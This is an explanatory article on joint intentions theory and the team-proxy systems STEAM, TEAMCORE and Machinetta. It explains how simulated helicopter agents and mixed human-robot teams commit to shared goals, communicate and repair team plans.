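# Team proxies based on joint intentions theory: STEAM, TEAMCORE and Machinetta in human-robot teams

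## Why cooperating machines needed a general model of teamwork

A team proxy is a program that handles coordination for one team member, which may be a robot, a piece of software or a person. The proxy exchanges messages with the other members' proxies, tracks what the team is doing and works out with them who does which job, while the member does the job itself. The idea grew out of joint intentions theory, an account from 1990–91 of what people commit to when they agree to do something together. Milind Tambe, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, turned that theory into a working set of rules called STEAM (a Shell for TEAMwork) in 1996–97. Two generations of proxies followed, TEAMCORE in 1999 and Machinetta, for large teams whose members differ widely, in 2003.

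### The helicopter company

STEAM grew out of problems with a simulated company of attack helicopters. Since 1983 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had been developing a networked synthetic battlefield where the military could train more cheaply and safely than in the field. According to *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield* (Hill, Chen and colleagues, 1997), its main weakness was that simulated vehicles could follow a route in formation or attack an objective, but a human controller had to move them from each task to the next. DARPA wanted several thousand vehicles in a single exercise. The group therefore wrote programs to pilot a company of up to eight helicopters, and another program to command the company. One person playing the battalion commander could then write orders for three companies at a time, some 18 to 24 aircraft.

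In a typical mission, the company flew 25 to 50 kilometres to a holding area and waited while one or two scouts checked the battle position, from which the company would attack. After the scouts reported back, the others moved up and hid behind ridges, rising to fire missiles and then dropping out of sight again. Afterwards everyone regrouped and flew home.

The first version coordinated the pilots with rules that programmers wrote by hand for this mission. For example, after checking the battle position, a scout ran a plan just to tell those waiting that it had finished. Each pilot except the leader also followed an assigned partner in formation, and Tambe, in *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments* (1996), reports that all coordination within the company eventually ran through these partnerships. This worked well enough for demonstrations with two or three pilots and few enemies.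 But when the company entered a three-day exercise in October 1995, with up to 400 agents on the battlefield, its teamwork proved inadequate, although its helicopter tactics were adequate.

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) lists nine breakdowns from the exercises and demonstrations of 1995–96. In one, the commander broke off an engagement and flew back to base alone, abandoning its company at the battle position. The 1996 paper, which says the commander left because the mission was complete, traces the failure to the partner scheme. The commander had lost its partner in the fighting, and had therefore lost its link to everyone else.

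In another breakdown, a lone scout flew forward from the holding area and crashed into a hillside, and the other pilots waited there indefinitely for its message. On a different occasion, one pilot finished processing its orders before its teammates did and left for the battle position while they stayed at home base. Another time, the orders didn't assign a scout, but the company still flew to the holding area, halted, and waited for a scout's report.

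The two stranded companies needed different fixes, although they looked the same from outside. A rule for replacing a crashed scout would have rescued the first company but not the second, which had no scout to begin with.

### Why one more rule was never enough

Tambe's group first tried writing another coordination rule after each failure. But nothing in the design helped them predict failures, so programmers could write a rule only after a failure had occurred in an actual run, and new failures kept occurring as the missions grew more complex. The rules were also useless outside attack-helicopter missions.

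Tambe later made a rough estimate of how many special-case rules the company would need. It performed 17 activities as a team, and each would need a rule for proposing the activity, one for agreeing to it and one for announcing that it was over, which makes 51. But whether a radio message is worth sending depends on how likely the teammates are to know already, how much harm their ignorance would do, and the drawbacks of sending it, such as taking up the channel or giving away a position. If every combination of those values needs its own version of each rule, two combinations are enough to push the total past a hundred, and Tambe thought the full set could run to hundreds. Nobody carried out this work, and Tambe designed the alternative to it. He concedes that a programmer could reduce the number by finding generalizations among the special cases, but argues that STEAM's 283 rules are just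 those generalizations.

The programs needed so many rules partly because each one represented only its own pilot's activities. It did not distinguish attacking the enemy, which the company did together, from hiding behind a ridge, which a pilot did alone. Some team activities were not represented at all. When scouts check a battle position while the others wait, no single pilot performs the whole activity, and a program that contains only "wait for the message" cannot be used to work out that waiting is pointless once a scout has crashed. The same limitation caused a milder failure in the 1996 list, in which pilots at the back of a formation concluded that they had not reached a waypoint, although their leader had. Since they were flying as a team, the team's arrival should have been enough.

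Tambe concluded that agents needed explicit team plans and general rules about members' obligations to one another while carrying them out. An agent could infer from these plans and rules that a commander who ends an engagement must tell the others. Their reuse is the best early evidence that such rules can be general. The programmers reused all 283 rules in a second simulation, of transport helicopters and their escorts, and wrote no new coordination rules for it. A simulated soccer team used only 110, largely because its players were poor at recognizing when a teammate had failed.

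In their retrospective *Evolution of a Teamwork Model*, Schurr, Okamoto and colleagues (2005), including Tambe, draw a stronger conclusion. They take success in combat simulation, soccer, office support and rescue as compelling evidence that principles of teamwork, rather than the peculiarities of each domain, account for the results. This inference seems too quick. Reuse shows that the rules are not tied to helicopters, but to show that they beat careful hand-written coordination, someone would have to build both for the same task and compare them.

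### The basic concepts

An agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions without step-by-step human control. The simulated pilots, for example, were agents that perceived their surroundings through simulated vision and radar. In papers on mixed teams, the word usually refers only to software, not to robots or people.

In this research, a plan is a set of rules for starting an activity, carrying it out and stopping it. For example, the company's plan for flying a route ends when the company arrives, or earlier if a pilot spots enemy tanks on the way. Tambe's papers call such a plan an "operator", a word that elsewhere in robotics means the person supervising the machines. A role is the part of a team plan that one member or subteam carries out, such as scouting the battle position while the rest of the company waits.

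A group mutually believes something when everyone in it believes it, believes that the others believe it, believes that the others believe that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, use the example of two drivers to show why a team needs mutual belief. Driver A is to lead driver B until B knows the way home, and each privately intends to do his part. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. Even if A would in fact stop, B cannot be sure of that and may be afraid to pull over. Good intentions are not enough, because each driver has to guess how the other will interpret his actions. An agreed signal that each can see the other has noticed removes the problem. For a program, a belief is an entry in its memory, and each agent keeps its own copy of what it takes the team to believe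 mutually, so the copies can come to differ when the radio is unreliable.

Proxies depend on a distinction between coordination decisions and task decisions. Coordination decisions concern how the team works together, such as who scouts. Task decisions concern how to do the work, such as which valley the scout should fly along to stay hidden. A proxy makes some or all of the coordination decisions for its team member, who makes the task decisions. In *Getting Robots, Agents and People to Cooperate*, Scerri, Johnson and colleagues (2003) compare a proxy to a personal assistant. In their earthquake-rescue scenario, a paramedic carries a proxy on a handheld computer. If a robot finds an injured person it cannot help, the robot's side can offer the role of helping to the paramedic, who then decides how to treat the patient.

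In decision theory, a program that has to choose under uncertainty can compare its options by their expected utility. The expected utility of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company at the holding area gives its silent scout a 20% chance of still being alive, values a report at 100 and sets a penalty of 30 for waiting. Waiting then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10. If flying home counts as zero, the company should fly home.

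That calculation treats the choice as a single event, whereas the company could wait a minute and then think again. A Markov decision process is a model for such repeated choices. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward or cost for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so anything relevant from the past has to be part of the state. For the waiting company, a state could record the minutes elapsed and whether the scout has reported, and the actions could be to wait, to send a second scout or to go home. If V(s) is the most that the company can expect to gain from state s onward, then, for a problem with a fixed end,

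V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where R is the immediate reward for action a, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all the possible next states. Working back from the last minute gives a policy, meaning a best action for every state: perhaps to wait for six minutes and then send someone else. Scerri and colleagues turn to a multi-agent relative of this model for choosing what team members should tell one another.

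### From joint intentions to Machinetta

- **1990–91.** Hector Levesque and José Nunes at the University of Toronto, with Philip Cohen at SRI International in California, asked what a team has that a set of well-coordinated individuals lacks. Their answer was a joint commitment, which obliges a member who privately learns that the goal is finished or hopeless to let the others know. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, took up the same question, again contrasting a convoy with ordinary traffic. The 1990 paper offered the theory as groundwork and left its use in computer systems to others.

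- **1995.** Nick Jennings built what Tambe calls probably one of the first serious applications, a system named GRATE* for managing electricity transport. It appears to have dealt with teams of three agents, and with one joint goal and one joint plan at a time.

- **1996–97.** Tambe developed STEAM at the Information Sciences Institute, with DARPA money, to replace the helicopter company's hand-written coordination. It had to cope with teams of up to sixteen, with subteams inside them, and with radio messages that could be costly or dangerous to send.

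- **1999.** STEAM's rules sat inside each agent's own knowledge base, so an agent could join a team only if somebody was able to modify its code. Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues, in *Toward Team-Oriented Programming* (1999), moved the rules into a separate program wrapped around each agent. This was TEAMCORE. David Pynadath and Tambe built it at the same institute with two visitors, Nicolas Chauvat from the carmaker PSA Peugeot-Citroën and Lawrence Cavedon from RMIT in Melbourne.

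- **2000.** The institute's researchers extended the proxies to people. Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues, in *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members* (2000), point out a difficulty that helicopters had not posed, namely that people differ in how much autonomy they are willing to grant. Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues (2000), in *Electric Elves*, envisioned a proxy for every person in an organization, able to volunteer its owner for a team in an emergency.

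- **2003.** The older proxies gave a role to the first volunteer, who might be a poor choice, or auctioned it, which put too heavy a load on proxies and communication channels once a team was large. STEAM also needed its designers to specify in advance what each failure of coordination would cost, and in a disaster zone with many interacting plans nobody could. Paul Scerri and his colleagues at the institute set out these problems for teams of robots, agents and people. In July of that year Scerri, Pynadath and colleagues (2003), in *Team Oriented Programming and Proxy Agents*, presented Machinetta as the next generation of the proxies, with first results from two domains.

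## Joint intentions: what team members are committed to

### A convoy and ordinary traffic

Drivers who set out together as a convoy are a team, while drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they also move at the same time and avoid each other by following signs and rules. To explain the difference, Levesque and colleagues began by rejecting other theorists' proposal that a convoy is a team because each driver intends to do his part and they all mutually believe this.

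That answer fails because one driver can learn something that the other doesn't know. In the two-car example, in which A leads until B knows the way home, A may realize that he doesn't know where B lives. A rational agent gives up a goal it believes impossible, so A can speed away and leave B behind, puzzled. Even if this never happens, B may wrongly conclude from an odd turn that A can no longer lead him, and make other plans for getting home.

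In a working convoy, driver A signals when it is time to start, the two drivers keep each other in sight, and driver B signals when he knows his way. Until B signals, A assumes that B is still following. The drivers don't have to agree on each of these habits separately. Levesque and colleagues wanted a definition of acting together from which the habits would follow.

### The joint persistent goal

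Levesque and colleagues built their account of joint intentions up from the commitment of a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is false, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true or never will be. The goal can also depend on a reason, q, and the agent may drop the goal if it stops believing q. They call such an agent "fanatically" committed because, under this definition, it can't drop p for a more important goal.

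The definition of individual commitment can't be extended to a team just by replacing belief with mutual belief throughout, as if the team were one agent. Suppose one member privately discovers that p is impossible. He has to drop the goal, so the team no longer shares it, although the definition requires them to share it until everyone mutually believes p is impossible. By that definition, the team was never committed. Letting members drop the goal as soon as mutual belief lapses would be no better, because any uncertainty about a teammate would then end the agreement.

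The final definition therefore asks less of each member while the team is working. A team has a joint persistent goal to achieve p, relative to q, when three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that p is currently false.
2. They mutually believe that they all want p to become true eventually.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each of them holds p as a weak achievement goal.

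In symbols, with MB for mutual belief, □¬p for "p will never be true", MG for the second condition and WMG for the mutual belief in everyone's weak goals,

JPG(p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL[ MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q), WMG(p) ].

A member holds p as a weak achievement goal if it either believes that p is not yet true and wants it to be, or has privately discovered that p is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant and is committed to making this a mutual belief of the team.

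The obligation to tell the others follows from the third condition. Suppose a scout alone learns that its company's target has left. The scout can no longer have the attack as an ordinary goal, so the joint persistent goal is already over. But the weak goals must last until there is mutual belief, which there isn't yet. The scout's weak goal can now only be a commitment to letting the company know, and this obligation remains even though the joint persistent goal that created it has ended.

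The irrelevance clause, q, covers goals that are still possible but no longer worth pursuing. The 1990 paper let the whole team disband once its members mutually believed q was false. But its definition of a weak goal covered only a member's private discovery that p was achieved or impossible, so a member who alone learned that q was false still had to keep p as a goal. Smith and Cohen's *Toward a Semantics for an Agent Communications Language* (1996) adds this case to the definition, and Tambe uses that version too.

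Joint commitment sometimes keeps members working on a goal that is no longer worth pursuing, because one who merely suspects that a teammate has given up must carry on until the team has settled the matter. Levesque and colleagues argue that this is still rational because a member can count on his partner to tell him if he is wasting his time. They add that the project would collapse if everyone quit at the first suspicion, much as two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma both lose when each protects himself. Cohen and Levesque describe the arrangement as overhead in return for a way of sharing the load that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

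A joint intention is a joint persistent goal to have carried out an action together, with the members mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. This explains why people say "ready" before lifting something heavy and "uh-huh" while listening. Each partner is committed to the whole result, but his commitment to his own part depends on what the other does. Someone who sees that his partner can't lift the other end of a piano may leave his own end on the floor.

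When a member simply loses interest, Smith and Cohen concede that the model cannot treat this as a broken commitment, the natural description, but only as a sign that no joint persistent goal existed to begin with. That is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know which member of a failed team was at fault.

The 1990 definitions cover two agents, and with a third it becomes less clear who is committed to whom. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026), which develops a new logic for such cases, gives an example in which every two members of a group are committed to each other but the group as a whole has no joint commitment. Tambe states the conditions for a team of any size, so a member who learns that the team's goal is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant must tell the entire team.

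### Requesting, confirming and refusing

The definition describes a team that already exists. Smith and Cohen show how members can form one by exchanging messages. The process starts with a persistent weak achievement goal, their term for a commitment that a single member makes before the others have agreed.

The requester commits first. It hopes that the other agent will do the task, and do it because of the request, but it cannot guarantee either. It must at least get the other agent to believe that the two of them mutually believe the requester has made its commitment. If the requester comes to think that this has failed, for example because the message got lost, it has to try again. Meanwhile, it must tell the other agent if it learns that the task is finished or pointless, even though the other agent does not yet have any obligation to it.

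The other agent then confirms or refuses. By confirming, it takes on a matching commitment that depends on the requester's, so if the requester withdraws, the reason for the joint goal is gone. Once both know that the request and confirmation were made, they have a joint persistent goal. A refusal releases the requester from its obligations to that agent, though the requester may still want the task done and look for another way. An agent can also make a counteroffer, which Smith and Cohen build from a refusal and a statement that the agent would accept a different request.

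In Tambe's version for larger teams, everyone has to confirm, and one refusal prevents the joint goal. He leaves negotiation after a refusal to future work. Two of the helicopter failures show why the duty to retry matters. In one, the commander sent instructions while some pilots were busy with other tasks, and the instructions were lost. In the other, two companies were accidentally using the same radio channels, interference destroyed a commander's first message, and that commander's company waited indefinitely. A commander following the protocol would have noticed the missing confirmations and sent the message again.

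Ending the commitment also requires an exchange of messages. When the agent reports that it has done the task and the requester believes the report, both can stop pursuing the task. But they still have to establish mutual belief that the task is done, so the requester replies that it agrees. If it disagrees, both remain committed to the task.

### A search from request to termination

In this invented case, robot A, robot B and a firefighter search one floor of a smoky office building for a missing caretaker. The goal p is that the team has searched every room on the floor, and q is that the caretaker is still missing.

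| Event | What the theory requires |
|---|---|
| Robot A asks the other two to search the floor with it for as long as the caretaker is missing. | Only A is committed. If it now learned that the caretaker was safe, it would have to tell both of them. |
| Robot B confirms. The firefighter, in a stairwell with no reception, does not answer. | There is no joint goal yet. A cannot assume that she heard, so it repeats the request. |
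| She hears the second request, and her confirmation reaches both robots. | All three now have a joint persistent goal. Each wants the whole floor searched, including the others' rooms. |
| B finishes its own rooms. | B is still committed, because the floor as a whole is unfinished. |
| A colleague outside radios the firefighter that the caretaker has left by another exit. | She can stop searching, but she has to let both robots know. |
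| She reports the news. B acknowledges it, but A is behind a concrete wall and gets nothing. | A rightly continues its search, and she has to keep trying. |
| A comes back into range, receives the message and acknowledges it to both. | Once all three mutually believe that the caretaker is safe, the team can disband. |

If the firefighter had refused at the start because another crew needed her, the three would not have become a team. A could then have made a new request, asking B to search the floor as a team of two.

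Smith and Cohen offer their formulas as a specification of how team members should behave, so nobody in this example has to reason in modal logic. They expected some team members to be people. A programmer can build a robot to meet the specification, but the firefighter has to remember to radio the robots herself.

### Agreeing on how to reach the goal

All three searchers could meet every condition above and still work against each other. One robot might open doors to let the smoke out while the other closes them to hold back the fire. Tambe reports Nick Jennings's objection that members who share only a goal may pursue it in different ways whose effects cancel out, so the team makes no progress.

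Jennings's own theory, joint responsibility, commits members to a common plan as well as a common goal. In *On Being Responsible*, he describes it as specifying what must hold before joint work can start, how members should then act in their own work and towards one another, and the minimum each must satisfy. Jennings and Mamdani (1992) present it as including the joint persistent goal and refining it by adding states of the plan to states of the goal. This lets the robots report that their agreed route is blocked without implying that the search is over.

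GRATE* applied this theory to electricity networks. Jennings writes in *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving using Joint Intentions* that its predecessor, GRATE, had also helped diagnose faults in the controller of a particle accelerator. Pynadath and Tambe (2002) report in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that, in Jennings's experiments, joint responsibility wasted less of the community's effort than competing methods. Their model reproduced this advantage under many settings of an example problem, but they also found settings in which the competing methods may do better.

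Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus addressed the same problem with a theory of plans called SharedPlans. It describes a group through its members' individual attitudes rather than a joint state of mind. One of these attitudes is "intending that". A person can intend to carry a ladder, but she can also intend that her colleague get the ladder upstairs, which gives her a reason to help him or give him information. In a full SharedPlan, as Tambe summarizes it, all members intend that the group do the task, and they mutually believe in one recipe, a set of steps that amounts to doing the task. For each step, an individual or subgroup has a full plan. The others need only believe that a suitable recipe for that step exists, without knowing its details.

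Most teams only ever have a partial SharedPlan, with some steps undecided or some jobs unassigned. If nobody has taken the east stairwell, the members intend that somebody should, so one of them may volunteer or persuade another to go.

The two theories also explain messages differently. Under joint intentions, a scout reports that it has finished because it has a duty to tell the team when a team activity ends. Under SharedPlans, the scout has to reason that the company's next step is to advance, that it intends the company to do so, and that the company can't until it knows the scouting is over. This takes more work, but unlike the duty to report an ending, the same reasoning can also lead the scout to include the enemy's coordinates, which the pilots need to choose good firing positions.

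The same weakness is worse in the building search. If all three searchers finish their own rooms, the whole floor has been searched, but none of them knows it. A joint persistent goal, as defined, requires them to report what they believe about the whole floor, and no one has anything to report yet. With a shared plan that divided up the rooms, they would know which reports they needed from one another.

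Tambe combined the two approaches in STEAM, which builds on joint intentions but arranges them in a hierarchy so that members agree on each step. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) also treats plans as commitments, citing both Cohen and Levesque and Grosz and Kraus. It warns that putting a goal into machine-readable form does not ensure that everyone interprets it compatibly or that it stays up to date, a caution that applies to both theories. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) comes closer to a working equivalent, though neither paper implements the 1990 definitions. It proposes shared intentions that industrial agents can register, monitor and retire while a plant is running, and argues that older methods such as bidding for tasks don't keep track of intentions in this way.

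### Mutual belief over an unreliable channel

The theory depends on the team being able to reach mutual belief. The coordinated attack problem suggests that it often can't. Two allied generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but either loses if he attacks alone, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send. The first general proposes an attack at dawn, but he doesn't want to move until he knows that the second has agreed. The second sends his agreement, but he in turn can't tell whether it arrived.

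More replies do not help. Suppose that some exchange of messages were enough to guarantee a joint attack, and take the shortest one. The general who sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrives, so he attacks whether or not it does. The other general must then also attack in both cases, or he would sometimes leave his ally to fight alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would be enough, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest. A joint attack can be guaranteed only if the generals would attack without exchanging any messages. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved the general result in 1984 that if messages can get lost, no exchange of them can create common knowledge, the equivalent of mutual belief with knowledge in place of belief.

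Levesque and colleagues mention the puzzle only as a case where acting alone is worse than useless. For simplicity, they assume that a team can always reach the correct mutual belief, and they do not consider a member who discovers that communication is impossible. If mutual belief had to meet the standard of common knowledge, the firefighter in the example could never finish establishing it, because she would need to know that A had received her news, A would need to know that she had received its acknowledgement, and so on.

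Belief is easier to establish than knowledge, though. A program can be written to record something as mutually believed after one acknowledgement and seek no more. Smith and Cohen's definitions already use a one-sided notion of this kind, in which a single agent believes, perhaps falsely, that something is mutually believed. They say that mutual knowledge follows from an assertion if the network functions, the channels are reliable, the speaker is sincere and the message does not make its own content untrue. A radio in a burning building may well not be a reliable channel.

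Some situations need fewer messages. Pynadath and Tambe point out that mutual belief is immediate if every member can see that the goal is achieved and all of them know this about one another. Levesque and colleagues suggest that the irrelevance clause, q, could also contain an expiry date. If the searchers agree beforehand to give up at noon, and trust one another's clocks, their commitment ends at noon without any messages.

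GRATE* takes the most direct approach, in which an agent announces that the goal is achieved as soon as it believes so. Pynadath and Tambe's analysis assumes that every message arrives instantly and correctly, so one such message is enough. They criticize joint intentions theory for telling members to attain mutual belief without considering communication costs, which STEAM does consider.

Repeated acknowledgements can make misunderstandings rare, which may be good enough for a search team, so the proof doesn't rule out teamwork over unreliable radios. But the proof does weaken the argument that persisting is rational because a partner will eventually say if the goal should be dropped. If the channel loses messages, the partner may have tried to say so and failed, which is a good reason to build a time limit into the commitment.

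*Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams of language models on seven families of puzzles that divide information, communication and the authority to act among the members. Even with explicit descriptions of their teammates' limitations, the models tried to send messages that the intended recipient had no way of receiving. *Sanzaru* does not apply joint intentions theory, but its result is relevant to applying the theory to such teams, because a commitment to inform a teammate is of little use if the agent picks a channel the teammate can't perceive.

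### Keeping a condition true

A joint persistent goal begins with something false that the team wants to make true. Much of what a convoy does is maintain something already true, since its cars start out together and have to stay together. The 1990 paper proves that the follower must signal when he knows his way, but adds that more complex properties of the convoy require a joint commitment to more than completing the trip.

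Sanjeev Kumar and Philip Cohen later extended the theory to maintenance goals, as Kaminka, Yakir and colleagues report in *Towards Collaborative Task and Team Maintenance* (2007). An agent maintaining a condition p adopts the goal of making p true whenever it stops believing that p holds. The maintenance goal is persistent if the agent keeps it at least until it believes that maintaining p is impossible or that the goal is irrelevant. Kumar and Cohen applied this to teams of web services, using a fixed protocol.

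Kaminka and colleagues wanted robots to act before the condition failed. When several robots follow a leader, a purely reactive team waits until one has fallen too far behind and then corrects the distance. In a proactive team, the leader keeps broadcasting its position so that the followers can adjust their speed gradually. The original joint intentions theory explains why a robot would report that the formation has broken, but not why the leader would keep sending its position while the formation holds.

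DIESEL, a system for software agents in virtual worlds, and BITE, a system for robots, implement both kinds of maintenance. Earlier versions of BITE had moved Sony's robot dogs in formation, but only the followers worked to keep their distance. The new mechanism makes everyone in a team activity responsible for maintaining the conditions attached to it. Teams that maintained conditions together performed significantly better in all the domains tested than those that relied on achievement goals or left maintenance to individuals. The same mechanism can maintain the team itself. If a task needs a fixed number of members and one drops out, the rest can recruit a replacement or merge with another team while the task continues.

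## How STEAM represents and repairs team plans

Joint intentions theory specifies team members' obligations to one another, but a program also needs a way to represent a shared activity, detect when it has failed and repair it. Tambe (1997), in *Agent Architectures for Flexible, Practical Teamwork*, lists what STEAM adds to the theory: a way for members to enter a commitment together, constructs for monitoring and repairing a joint intention, and a calculation of whether a message is worth sending. All of these operate on team plans, which the first helicopter pilot agents did not have.

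### Team plans

Each of those pilots was a hierarchy of plans written in Soar, a general architecture for building agents. The plan for executing the mission included a plan for engaging the enemy, which in turn included plans for hiding and firing. STEAM keeps the hierarchy but lets a plan belong to a team. Executing the mission, flying the planned route and engaging the enemy become team plans, while hiding behind a ridge remains an individual plan.

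A team plan has the same parts as an individual plan. But a pilot that selects a team plan enters a joint intention, so the others must commit to it at the start and the pilot can't stop without telling them. The company's wait at the holding area is now one team plan, with scouting and waiting as separate subplans.

When an agent selects a plan, STEAM labels it with an executing agent, which can be the whole team, a subteam or the agent itself. This label alone determines whether the plan is a team plan or an individual one. The agent can work out the label when it selects the plan, so programmers don't have to fix in advance who executes it. The same hierarchy can therefore serve a company of eight or the three pilots left after a battle.

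As the mission proceeds, joint and individual intentions build up in layers. The company jointly intends to execute the mission and, as part of it, to engage the enemy. Within that engagement, each pilot forms its own intention to use its weapons. If a subteam takes on a step, the other members need to know only whether it still intends to do the step, not how it will do it. In a test run of STEAM's 1996 predecessor, Tambe used the share of team plans in a pilot's active hierarchy as a rough measure of how closely the company was cooperating. The share was 80% in close formation and 33% during the attack, and never fell to zero.

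*Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* (Nair and Tambe, 2011) gives a complete team plan in a later notation. A task force of helicopters has to carry cargo through enemy terrain after scouts have made one of three routes safe. The plan can start when the task force mutually believes it is at the starting point. It contains subplans for scouting, for transport and for bringing up the remaining scouts, and scouting must finish before either of the others begins. The plan becomes unachievable if, for example, the task force mutually believes that the scouting can't be done. It has no irrelevance condition.

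### The team state

Conditions like these refer to mutual beliefs, which each agent has to store. A STEAM agent has a private state for its individual plans and a team state for its team plans. The team state lists the members, subteams, leader and radio channels, along with facts about the mission such as the coordinates of a landing zone. Each agent keeps its own copy of the team state and of a separate state for each subteam it belongs to.

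To keep these copies consistent, STEAM allows only a team plan to change the state of the team executing it. A pilot that notices something new records it in its private state rather than the team state, because the others may not know it.

The result is still weaker than the theory's mutual belief. Nair and Tambe say that practical systems replace the endless levels of belief with a single private one, in which an agent believes that everyone in the team believes the fact. In addition, an agent that ends a team plan in Tambe's pseudo-code broadcasts the reason and then immediately updates its own copy of the team state, without waiting for the acknowledgement that Smith and Cohen's protocol requires. If the radio loses the message, the copies differ and the sender cannot tell. The 1996 version assumed that messages arrive, and in 1997 Tambe left unreliable channels to future work.

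Existing agent architectures needed three changes to support this: team plans, team states and the restriction on changing them. Tambe kept the remaining teamwork rules in a separate module because building them into the architecture could have made the agents' behaviour too rigid. But he wanted teamwork inside the agent, and agreed with Barbara Grosz that it has to be part of the design from the start. Soon afterwards, the TEAMCORE proxies instead added teamwork to finished agents by wrapping the rules around them.

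### A flight home that ends early

In one of Tambe's examples, the company is flying back to base when a pilot sees enemy tanks on the route. The flight begins with the exchange of requests and confirmations that creates a joint persistent goal. In STEAM, the team leader makes the request and repeats it if the joint intention doesn't form within a time limit.

STEAM leaves out negotiation and doesn't use refusals, so a subordinate that would have chosen a different plan adopts the leader's choice. The subordinate can still report a fact that makes the leader's plan unachievable, but it can't argue that another plan would be better.

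During the flight, each pilot compares its private beliefs with the conditions for ending the plan. The plan is achieved if the team reaches the base and unachievable if there are enemy tanks on the route. When pilot 4 sees tanks, the sighting matches a condition but is not in the team state, so STEAM gives pilot 4 the goal of communicating it. Pilot 4 broadcasts its own name followed by "terminate-JPG fly-flight-plan evade tank elaborations 61000 41000 right".

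The first half of the message is an instruction to the company to end its joint persistent goal of flying the route, in order to evade a tank. A separate mechanism adds the half after "elaborations", which gives the tank's coordinates and direction. The designer has declared that the plan for evading needs this information, so STEAM looks it up and attaches it. STEAM thus avoids the reasoning that SharedPlans would require, but the agent passes on only the kinds of information that the designer foresaw.

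The other pilots check the reported fact against their own copies of the plan, update their team states and end the flight plan. The company then evades the tanks as a team, instead of pilot 4 turning away alone first. If the plan had belonged to a subteam, only that subteam would have received the message.

An early demonstration shows why a team must also be told when a plan becomes irrelevant. While the company was evading an enemy vehicle, one pilot destroyed it with gunfire and told nobody, so the others planned a long detour around a threat that no longer existed. In STEAM, destroying the vehicle makes the detour irrelevant, and the pilot that knows this must inform the company.

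The company originally flew over enemy vehicles. The programmers added evasion later, after the human pilots who advised the project asked for it. They had to write the new manoeuvres, but to coordinate them they only had to add one condition under which the flight plan becomes unachievable.

### How roles combine

A team plan can also fail because one of its members fails. In the original theory, a joint goal dissolves as soon as one member is known to have dropped it. Under this rule, a company of eight helicopters would end its mission after losing one. In 1996, Tambe changed the rule so that a joint commitment survives the loss of a member unless that member's role was critical.

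The designer uses three relations to specify how roles contribute to the plan, and STEAM uses these relations to determine which roles are critical. Below, OP means that the team plan succeeds, and opᵢ means that member i, which may be a whole subteam, performs its role.

| Relation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AND-combination | OP ⇔ op₁ ∧ op₂ ∧ … ∧ opₙ | Waiting while scouts check the battle position takes both scouts and pilots who wait. |
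| OR-combination | OP ⇔ op₁ ∨ op₂ ∨ … ∨ opₙ | The company can engage the enemy as long as one pilot can fight. |
| Role dependency | opᵢ ⇒ opⱼ | A pilot can follow the leader in formation only if the leader is flying. |

Designers can combine these relations. With (op₁ ∨ op₂) ∧ op₃, the plan survives the loss of member 1 or member 2, but not the loss of both or the loss of member 3.

Combining these relationships can also expose a hidden weakness. Tambe treats flying in formation as an OR-combination in which everyone depends on the lead helicopter. If helicopter 1 is a follower and helicopter 2 is the leader, the condition is (op₁ ∨ op₂) ∧ (op₁ ⇒ op₂), which is logically equivalent to op₂ alone. The team can therefore lose the follower but not the leader, although the OR alone would allow the loss of either.

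The formulas are useful only if agents can tell whether their teammates are performing their roles. A pilot can see that a helicopter has been destroyed, or a teammate may report that it has failed or changed roles. Soccer players instead have to infer from a teammate's movements whether, for example, it is running forward to receive a pass. STEAM adds two rules that apply in any domain. If nobody has a given role, nobody is performing it, and if every member of a subteam is incapable of its role, the subteam is too.

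### Repairing a team plan

When the formulas show that a plan has become unachievable, STEAM starts a repair, which is itself a team plan. The whole team is therefore committed to the repair, and members must tell one another if it succeeds or becomes impossible. In the 1996 version, individuals instead ran a special procedure separately, and the system could monitor only one predetermined specialist role in each team plan.

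If an outside event, such as the sighting of tanks, makes the plan unachievable, the response depends on the domain. If a member's failure does, each agent looks for a critical role failure, a single failed role that is enough to make the plan unachievable. Any failed role is critical in an AND-combination, but in an OR-combination a failed role is critical only if everyone else depends on it.

The company whose orders assigned no scout can be repaired in this way. On reaching the holding area, it adopts the plan of waiting while scouts check the battle position. This is an AND-combination and nobody has the scouting role, so the agents detect a critical role failure. They then take four steps:

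1. Each agent looks for candidates by comparing the needs of the role with its own capabilities and those of its teammates and subteams. The knowledge for this comparison is specific to the domain. Whoever caused the failure is not eligible.
2. The agent rules out candidates whose existing commitments are critical to the team. A pilot on whom all the others depend cannot take a new role.
3. A remaining candidate takes the role and announces this to the team. An individual volunteers itself, and the leader of a subteam volunteers the subteam. The announcement completes the repair.
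4. The substitute drops any old roles and commitments that conflict with the new one.

One of this company's subteams can scout. Its leader volunteers it, its members drop their conflicting commitments, and the company restarts the plan with the new assignment. The change applies only within that plan, so roles elsewhere in the mission stay the same.

The second step is unclear because Tambe gives a role in an AND-combination as an example of a critical commitment. Taken literally, this would rule out every pilot at the holding area, because waiting is the other half of the same AND-combination. Presumably the waiting role is critical only as a whole, so some pilots can leave it as long as others stay, but he doesn't say so.

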